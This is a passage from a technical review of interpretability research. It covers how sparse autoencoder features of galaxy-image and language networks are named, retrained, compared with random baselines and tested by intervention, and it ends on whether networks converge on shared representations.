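In an appendix, Wu and Walmsley tried to measure novelty by predicting each feature from all the Galaxy Zoo labels together. A feature that the labels couldn't predict might be new. They acknowledge that it might also mix several unrelated things, and noise or an unlabelled image flaw would give the same result. Agreement with existing labels can therefore show that an SAE recovers familiar concepts, but it can't confirm a discovery.

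Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* that Wu and Walmsley didn't check whether Zoobot uses the features. Networks that are sparse by design, such as the one in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025), don't need this check because their predictions depend directly on the sparse features.

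### Naming an extracted feature

People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Wu and Walmsley show ten galaxies for each feature they illustrate. Language models can name features this way on a larger scale. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey methods that give one model the texts that most activate a feature in another model and have it write a short description, such as "references to the 1980s". For images, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method that gives the model the images that most activate a feature, sometimes with the inactive regions covered or with a heatmap of where the feature responds.

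The same examples can fit several names, as Räz argued about supplied concepts. If the ten galaxies that activate a feature most strongly have dust lanes, they are probably also edge-on and large in the image, and looking at them again can't show which of these traits the feature responds to. Testing the name "dust lane" on the same galaxies is also circular. The analyst chose the name to fit them, so they can't show that it is wrong.

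People can also find a convincing name for a direction that has no special role. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) tested this with BERT, an early language model. According to Shi and colleagues, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that scored highest on a single number in BERT's embeddings, 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random direction, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. At least some of the patterns were real, since annotators found far fewer in the random sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will have something in common. The same is likely to be true of galaxies. The names also depended on the collection of texts. Annotators gave one number in the embedding three incompatible descriptions when they used three different collections.

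A better test is to give the description to someone who hasn't seen the original examples. In a common version, a second language model receives only the description and some new text, and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. When Bills and others introduced this method and applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher.

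This test can still be too lenient. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A name that covered every use of "stop" got a high score, because the score depended more on including the right examples than on excluding the wrong ones. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses separate tests for the two kinds of error. In one, a model writes new examples from the name, and many of them won't activate the feature if the name is too broad. In the other, the model uses the name to recognise examples that activate the feature, and it will miss some if the name is too narrow.

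*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids most of these problems. Two language models write descriptions from one set of articles, and each tests the other's descriptions on a separate set. The test includes examples that activate the feature weakly as well as strongly, and harder negative examples, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For galaxies, these negative examples might be edge-on disks without visible dust. If a person or model given only the name "dust lane" could pick out the galaxies that activate the feature from a set that included such disks, that would be good evidence for the name. Wu and Walmsley don't report a test of this kind.

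Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the tests are well designed. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that most of the variation in naming scores comes from researchers' choices, such as which texts they use. The choice of texts also determines which features they can score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports that shortcuts in public evaluation data can inflate scores.

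### SAEs on other scientific images

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied SAEs to two sets of satellite embeddings, AlphaEarth and Tessera. AlphaEarth describes each 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers, and Tessera uses 128. The main SAEs had 1,024 features, of which about 16 were active at a time. Benson and colleagues compared each feature with published maps of 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. In AlphaEarth, 88% of the SAE features matched at most one group, and most matched none. Each of the original numbers in the embedding typically matched 12 groups.

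They treat a small number of matches as a sign that a feature is specific, whereas Wu and Walmsley treat a high correlation as a sign that it is meaningful. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a feature that matches no map could represent a useful subtype, something new, or nothing in particular.

Benson and colleagues also trained an SAE whose decoder directions were random and fixed, so only the encoder learned. Its features also matched few concepts, so the small number of matches comes from sparsity and doesn't show that training found meaningful directions. Training the directions did make the rebuilt embeddings more accurate, leaving about an eighth as much variance unexplained. Wu and Walmsley's study had no such comparison, so we don't know how well an SAE with random directions would have scored on the Euclid galaxies.

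*SCALE* (2026) trained an SAE on images of cancer tissue and treats each of the SAE's 12,288 features as only a "candidate morphological concept".

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Beattie, Stevens and colleagues tested whether SAEs could rediscover concepts that people already knew. They used DINOv3, a large image network trained without labels, and a collection of photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. They counted how many types of object had at least one feature that matched reasonably well, rather than averaging over features, which prevents duplicate features from raising the score. A basic SAE covered 26% of the types, PCA 8% and k-means clustering 3%. A Matryoshka SAE with a top-k rule covered 58%.

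The SAEs had 16,384 features and PCA had 256, so the SAEs had many more chances of a match. But k-means also had 16,384 clusters and did worst, which suggests that the number of features or clusters alone doesn't explain the result.

Beattie and colleagues then trained an SAE on photographs of fish and compared its features with ten labelled body parts. The SAE recovered rare parts less reliably than parts that took up more of the images. This matters for Euclid because Wu and Walmsley hope SAEs will find galaxy features too rare for people to have noticed.

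The last experiment used *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved to look almost identical. For each of three lookalike pairs, Beattie and colleagues ranked the features by how well they separated the two species. The score was

$$2\,\left\lvert p - \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rvert,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a random butterfly of one species has a higher feature value than a random butterfly of the other. It is 0 if the feature doesn't separate the species and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

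An expert on the team examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair. Between 60% and 100% of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the species apart, such as the fringe of the hindwing, and the top feature matched one for every pair. The expert had to interpret the features by looking at examples, but the ranking didn't depend on their names. The features that matched no known trait could be undiscovered differences between the species or quirks of the photographs. Beattie and colleagues present the study as a test of the method and leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

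## Repetition, baselines and interventions as tests of extracted features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) always produces features, and people can find convincing names for many of them. Some of these features may reflect how the network represents its inputs. Others may depend on the SAE's random starting weights or its size, or on patterns in the data that even an untrained network would preserve. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by retraining SAEs, applying them to untrained networks, and altering features to see how the network's output changes.

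### Training the same autoencoder again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 features and learned from the activations of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order.

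An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them. They compared directions by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if one SAE's "bar" direction is (1, 0), the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the other SAE has a similarity of 0.8 to it. An algorithm gave each feature its own partner in the other SAE, choosing the pairs that made the average similarity as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose did this once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

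By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in each had no partner in any of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A good description therefore doesn't show that another training run would produce the same feature.

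In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how often features reappear. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A feature found in 92 of the others has a reappearance rate of 92/95, or 0.97. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. The results depended on the type of SAE.

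| Type of SAE | Features active on average | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most stable design also rebuilt the embeddings least accurately, so stability alone isn't a reason to prefer it. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and with the top-k design, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

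Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features and, separately, sets of unstable features. They made the unstable sets four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the rebuilt embeddings and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. Unstable features also responded more often to superficial patterns, such as a particular string of letters.

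But an unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the network. Suppose a network uses a plane within its embedding to represent several kinds of dust lane. Two SAEs could both find the plane but describe it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs did occupy much the same region of the embedding. They also reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. The 20 features that lay in a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. They caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real network. Where it does, the features' directions are the SAE's way of describing a plane that the network uses.

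Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single run can predict which features will reappear. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranks them correctly about 87% of the time. In the same study, about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active at a time, but almost none were stable when 256 were active. An astronomer who used a single SAE with many active features could therefore be studying directions that another run wouldn't find.

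Even a feature that reappears in every run can come from a flaw in the images, just as a stable cluster can.

### Is there one correct list of features?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the more ambitious hope that a large enough SAE would find a network's "canonical" units. They define a canonical set of units as unique (there is no alternative version), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

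To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature reduces the smaller SAE's error, the feature contributes information that the SAE lacked. If the error rises, the SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicates it. In an SAE with 1,536 features trained on GPT-2, 657 features had no close match in an SAE half its size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Wherever it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information, and they found such gaps at each increase in size they examined.

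To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 features. For example, a feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E", among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

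Large SAEs learn such combinations because one combined feature is sparser than two separate ones, which is also why absorption occurs. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, a small SAE can learn these six properties, but a larger one can learn all nine combinations, even though "blue square" is not a separate variable in the network.

The evidence that smaller SAEs are incomplete seems stronger than the evidence that features aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts listed for the "Einstein" direction don't fully account for it. The meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its own features might divide further. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

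### Networks that have learned nothing

A method for finding what a network has learned should find much less in an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. As a control, they also ran the trained models with each word replaced by new random numbers every time it appeared.

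A language model described 100 features from each SAE. Given each description and texts with certain words marked, it then judged whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored very similarly, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smaller models.

The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens with the entropy,

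$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $v$. A feature that responds only to "galaxy" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random models it stayed lower, and many features responded to just one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe, which helps to explain the high scores.

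One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. Galaxy images have structure too, so an untrained Zoobot would still give different embeddings to a large edge-on disk and a small round galaxy. An SAE might then find a feature for edge-on disks in those embeddings. That feature would track a real property of galaxies, but it would not be evidence that Zoobot had learned anything. This baseline can therefore show whether training produced a feature, but not whether the feature corresponds to something in the world.

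The two kinds of test are more informative together. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network and randomised the SAE. They first tested SAEs on artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. Each embedding had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. The top-k design recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct embeddings fairly well without finding the features that produced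 them.

They then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed. In a looser version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In a third, the encoder directions were fixed, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

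The looser version did almost as well as ordinary SAEs. Its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training with the same design. With another design, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, this baseline still leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it while keeping a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point. Completely fixed decoder directions are a better test, and they explained only 58% of the variance. Benson and colleagues likewise found that training the directions made satellite embeddings much easier to reconstruct. But this benefit hardly shows in some tests. When Korznikov and colleagues used the single best feature to recognise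 a concept such as a profession or a language, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one is likely to match the concept by chance.

Some of the tests themselves are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits SAEBench, a standard collection of tests, and concludes that researchers should stop using two of its measures. The others vary a good deal when repeated on the same SAE.

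### What changing a feature can prove

Changing a feature is the most direct way to find out whether it affects a network's output. Suppose a feature has the value $z_f$ and the direction $d_f$. To set its value to $\alpha$, a researcher changes the embedding from $x$ to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

and lets the rest of the network run as usual.

In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, a galaxy had the embedding (0.9, 0.2), and the SAE gave "bar" a value of 0.9 along the direction (1, 0). Setting this value to zero leaves (0, 0.2). The reading for "bar" falls from 0.9 to 0, so the direction affects the output. But the reading for "ring" rises from 0 to 0.17, because the directions for bars and rings overlap. This rise is a result of how the network stores the two properties, and doesn't show that bars prevent rings in galaxies.

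An intervention also doesn't confirm that a feature's name is correct. If a direction combines dust lanes with edge-on disks, erasing it could change the network's answers about either. Very large values of $\alpha$ can produce embeddings that no real input would, and the network's response then shows an effect the direction can have rather than its normal effect. If an intervention has no effect, the network may still use the property, since other features may carry the same information.

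Korznikov and colleagues tested whether successful interventions show that an SAE has found the right features. For example, they replaced some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to make the model give Japan as Paris's country but still give French as its language. A separate training step chose which features to replace. The score averaged how well the intervention made the intended change and how well it preserved other facts. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72–0.74, SAEs with fixed random decoder directions scored 0.57–0.62, and the looser baseline scored as high as 0.78.

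Researchers can edit a model fairly precisely without having found the variables the model itself uses, if they have enough directions and a trained procedure for choosing among them. The edits have real causal effects, but those effects are evidence about the whole set of chosen features, and a single feature from that set may have no clear role.

### Extracted features against supplied concepts

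For a known concept, researchers can compare an SAE feature with simpler methods that start from the concept itself. *AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, is a test of this kind for steering, which means making a language model bring a chosen topic into its answers. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

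$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}.$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one that never mentions the topic scores 0, however well written it is. SAEs did worse than several simple methods, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked best.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame. A language model had written the original labels from text that activated each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active in posts with the tag and mostly inactive in others. Features chosen this way steered the model Gemma-2-9b less well than prompting did, but on several of the forums they did about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

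This result shows that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest, but the comparison favours the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. AxBench chose its concepts without first checking that the SAE had a good feature for each, and used one strength for all of them. The new result therefore applies only to an SAE's best features, and doesn't show that an SAE has a usable feature for every concept someone might want. The method also needs labelled examples, whereas part of the appeal of an SAE is that it can be trained without them.

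SAEs have had similar trouble on other tasks. Korznikov and colleagues cite Kantamneni and others, who found that SAE features generalised poorly when used for probing. They also cite negative results from 2025 on practical uses of SAEs, including Google DeepMind's results on detecting harmful requests.

Peng and colleagues (2025) reply that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, not acting on known ones. This distinction seems reasonable. If astronomers want a direction for bars and have thousands of labelled galaxies, they can train a probe to find it directly, whereas an SAE may have split bars into several features or merged them with something else. An SAE that does worse than a probe on bars could still be useful for finding a pattern that nobody has labelled. But astronomers couldn't check such a pattern against labels, which is the easiest test. They would have to rely more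 on whether it reappears after retraining and is absent from an untrained network, and many SAE features do poorly on the retraining test.

### Features and the network's own variables

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a network and check each one for danger. This would require a strong version of the feature hypothesis, that everything a network computes can be written in terms of individually meaningful directions. A weaker version is only that networks represent many properties as directions. Probes and SAEs provide good evidence for the weaker version, but successful examples, however many, don't show how the rest of the network works.

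A network can also use a rule without having a feature for it. The network of Dieleman and colleagues shares its weights across rotated views, so no direction in its embedding has to represent the rule that rotating a galaxy doesn't change its type. A complete list of directions would omit this rule, even though it affects every answer.

Conversely, a direction may have a clear function in the network but not correspond to anything visible in the image. A network that counts spiral arms might use a direction to store a running total, or a correction that only a later layer uses. The galaxies that activate such a direction most might have nothing obvious in common, so an analyst could dismiss it as noise or give it a misleading name. To understand it, the analyst would have to work out the calculation it belongs to. Some of this work remains even for a well-named feature, since finding a "dust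 lane" direction doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognise dust lanes.

These arguments don't refute the strong hypothesis, but they shift the burden of proof to anyone who relies on it. SAEs can be useful even if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a network has one variable for bars and another for rings, and an SAE returns four features, one for each combination of having or lacking a bar and a ring. These features sort galaxies into groups that the network treats differently, and an astronomer can check the network's answers for each group, even though the features aren't the network's variables. The features would be less helpful for predicting how the network handles new kinds of galaxies. If the training data had no galaxies with both a bar and a ring, the SAE would have no feature for them, but the network could still combine its two variables.

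### Does a "dust lane" feature have one meaning?

Researchers call a unit monosemantic if it has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that they use at least five criteria to judge this, and that one unit can meet some and fail others. Suppose an SAE trained on Zoobot's embeddings has a feature named "dust lane", which is active for 1,000 galaxies in a test set with 1,500 dust-lane galaxies. The results in the table are imaginary.

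| Criterion | Imagined result | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to a coherent set of inputs | All 1,000 galaxies are edge-on disks, and 900 have dust lanes | Yes |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | It misses 600 of the 1,500 galaxies with dust lanes | No |
| It has a short description that fits its behaviour | People told only "edge-on disk, usually with a dark band" can pick out most of its galaxies | Yes |
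| It plays a single causal role | Erasing it lowers the predicted "edge-on" vote for some galaxies, but changes only the predicted bulge shape for others | Probably not |
| It cannot be split into smaller components | A larger SAE has separate features for straight and warped dust lanes | Depends on the purpose |

The result for the first criterion also depends on the measure of coherence. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes a score that uses a separate network to measure how similar the activating images are. The imagined feature would probably score well because edge-on disks look alike, but so would a feature that did not respond to dust.

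*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defines monosemanticity by only two requirements. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the network's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria provide evidence that a unit is monosemantic or make it easier for people to understand. By this standard, the imagined feature probably isn't monosemantic, even though it has a good description and a consistent set of images.

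The causal requirement needs care because one variable can have several effects. If erasing the feature always changed the "edge-on" vote and the bulge shape together, Zoobot might be using one variable for both. In the imagined results, the two effects occur in different galaxies, which suggests that the feature mixes two variables.

The level of detail matters for the concept as well. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which has one meaning if the categories are as broad as "mammal" but two if they are species. The same problem arises with straight and warped dust lanes. If Zoobot's "edge-on" votes don't depend on whether a lane is warped, splitting the feature adds nothing to an explanation of those votes. But if a warped lane raises Zoobot's merger votes, explaining them requires two separate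 features.

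## Agreement between networks, and between networks and people

If many networks arrive at similar embeddings, they may all have found structure that exists in the world. Retraining one design on the same data is a weak test of this, because a flaw in the images can affect every run in the same way. Agreement between networks with different designs, training data and kinds of input would be better evidence, as long as nothing else they have in common explains it.

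### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained in different ways, on different kinds of data, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and captions are both shadows of the same world, and larger networks recover more of that world. The hypothesis claims both that networks are becoming more alike and that reality is the cause, and the first claim could be true without the second.

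Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on similar embeddings. Training on more tasks leaves fewer embeddings that work well for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and networks of all sizes tend towards simple solutions.

They also prove a result about an idealised world made of separate events. A network there learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. In the best solution, the dot product of two embeddings equals, up to a constant,

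$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that observations $a$ and $b$ occur together. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they occur together with a probability of 0.05, the ratio is 5 and the value is about 1.6. Now suppose that every event produces its own unique image and its own unique caption. These probabilities are then the same for images as for captions, so an image network and a text network learn the same similarities.

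Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof strictly covers only observations that lose no information. Telescope images do lose information, since a blurred spiral galaxy and an elliptical one can produce almost the same picture. The probabilities also describe only the events that reach the training data. If a survey records only bright galaxies, the proof implies convergence on the statistics of bright galaxies.

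Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar embeddings. They then used images and captions from Wikipedia to compare vision networks with language models, and found that the better language models agreed more closely with the vision networks. But the agreement reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

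### Neighbour overlap and overall layout

That score is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each of $n$ inputs, a researcher finds the $k$ inputs with the most similar embeddings in network A, does the same in network B, and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose two networks each describe six galaxies with a single number.

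| Galaxy | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptical 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Elliptical 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Barred spiral 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Barred spiral 2 | 11 | 21 |
| Merger 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Merger 2 | 21 | 11 |

With $k = 1$, every galaxy has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 1. With $k = 2$, the overlap falls to 0.5 because the second-nearest galaxy always differs. Random lists would overlap by $k/(n-1)$ on average, or 0.2 for $k = 1$.

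Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall layout instead. It subtracts the average embedding, takes the dot product of every pair of embeddings within each network, and computes the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}},$$

where $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ are the dot products for galaxies $i$ and $j$ in the two networks. For the six galaxies it is only 0.25, because network A puts the barred spirals between the other two types and network B puts the mergers there. The reverse can happen too. If someone adds a little noise to a copy of an embedding, the overall layout hardly changes but close neighbours swap places.

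### The Aristotelian version

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. Two unrelated embeddings have a CKA above zero by chance, and this chance value grows with the number of entries in each embedding. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between deeper networks is more likely to be high by chance.

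To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times to find a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated pairs rarely exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

The correction turns a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 into 0.17. The paper applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and at 0.45 afterwards, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not necessarily on distances or the overall layout. This is weaker than the Platonic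 version, because two networks that agreed exactly on every distance would also agree on every neighbour.

The case against global convergence isn't settled. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, and Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a trend when it covers a search over layers. In one family of language models, it turned a positive trend of 0.68 between size and CKA into a negative one of −0.85, which looks like overcorrection. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend kept its direction.

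The evidence for local convergence also depends on how many inputs researchers compare. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept $k$ at 10 but increased the number of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two networks trained on the same kind of input still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets.

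Two networks can agree less about nearest neighbours as the set they are compared on grows. If a set of 1,000 galaxies has only two mergers, almost any two networks will pick each merger as the other's nearest neighbour. Among a million galaxies, one network might match a merger to another of the same colour, while the other network matches it to one at the same angle. When Koepke and colleagues increased $k$, the number of neighbours compared, to always cover the nearest 1% of the set, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that recent language models with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer agree more closely with vision networks.

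### Eleven families of networks and 45,000 galaxies

Astronomers can compare a network's embeddings with physical quantities as well as with other embeddings. In *The Platonic Universe* (2025, since revised), Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues tested eleven families of networks with 15 million to 28 billion weights. Most were trained on everyday photographs, videos or text. Only one family, AstroPT, was trained substantially on galaxy images, and one network, Specformer, was trained on spectra, which record a galaxy's brightness at each wavelength.

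For 45,000 galaxies, Borrell and colleagues took visible-light images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii and infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope. They trained linear probes on the embeddings to predict three quantities: redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance), stellar mass, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. They scored the probes with

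$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum(y-\bar{y})^2},$$

where $y$ is the catalogue value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. Perfect predictions score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

Larger networks generally did better. The rank correlation between size and average $R^2$ was 0.59 for the Subaru images and 0.51 for the Webb images. For stellar mass from Webb images, AstroPT's $R^2$ rose from 0.67 in its smallest version to 0.80 in its largest. The largest V-JEPA 2, which was trained on ordinary videos and photographs, reached 0.81. A network therefore doesn't need to be trained on galaxies for its embedding to preserve information about stellar mass. However, the catalogue values aren't fully independent of the images, because astronomers estimated them from brightness in many wavelength bands.

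Neighbour overlap rose with probe performance in every main comparison. When Borrell and colleagues paired networks of adjacent sizes from the same family, the rank correlation between overlap and $R^2$ was 0.68 to 0.72, depending on the survey. Networks with better probe scores also shared more neighbours with networks from other families, though the correlation was weaker, at about 0.45. CKA showed no significant trend in either test. Borrell and colleagues conclude that the results favour the Aristotelian hypothesis.

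The two measures can give very different results for the same embeddings. Borrell and colleagues took the largest ViT-MAE, a masked autoencoder, and compared its embeddings of Subaru images with its embeddings of the same galaxies from another ground-based survey. CKA was 95%, so the overall layouts were nearly the same, but the neighbour overlap was about 2%, so each galaxy's ten nearest neighbours were mostly different. The overlap was low partly because there were 102,000 galaxies to choose neighbours from.

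The smaller DINOv3 networks, which were trained to imitate one large "teacher" network, didn't fit the pattern. As their size increased, their overlap with the teacher on Webb images rose from 28% to 41%, while their average overlap with other families fell from 23% to 16%. Borrell and colleagues then left DINOv3 out of the tests that compared overlap with probe performance. This seems reasonable for studying the other families, but the trend they report doesn't cover every good network. Agreement rose with size, as predicted, in 62% of their comparisons when DINOv3 was included and 74% when it was left out.

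To test whether physical information contributes to the agreement, they removed the three probes' directions from the embeddings of 21 pairs of networks. Neighbour overlap fell by 7% of its value on average, and CKA by 21%. Removing the same number of random directions raised the overlap by 7% and left CKA unchanged. The physical directions therefore contribute to the agreement, but most of the neighbour overlap remained without them.

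### A redshift predictor that fails on another telescope

Several of the same researchers ran a harder test in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, October 2026). They asked whether a probe trained on embeddings from one telescope's images would work on embeddings from another's. They used 36 networks and paired Subaru images with four other sets of observations of the same galaxies, three of images and one of spectra.

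They first looked for agreement about neighbours at every layer. To estimate chance agreement, they shuffled the pairing of galaxies 9,999 times and kept the highest overlap from any layer each time. All 139 comparisons exceeded this baseline. Agreement wasn't generally strongest in the last layers, where one might expect it to be if networks gradually discarded the peculiarities of each telescope.

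For the main test, they trained probes on the final embeddings of 45,000 galaxies from either the Subaru or the Webb images, for 31 of the networks. The redshift probes had an average $R^2$ of 0.503 on other galaxies from the same telescope. They all scored below zero when applied unchanged to the other telescope's embeddings, with a median of −1.43. At that score, the squared errors are 2.43 times as large as if the probe had guessed the average redshift for every galaxy. Networks with more neighbour overlap didn't transfer significantly better, whether the probe predicted redshift, colour, brightness, stellar mass or star formation.

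A probe can fail this badly even when the two embeddings have the same shape. Suppose, for example, that an embedding is a single number, and a probe trained on the first telescope's embeddings has learned to divide it by 10.

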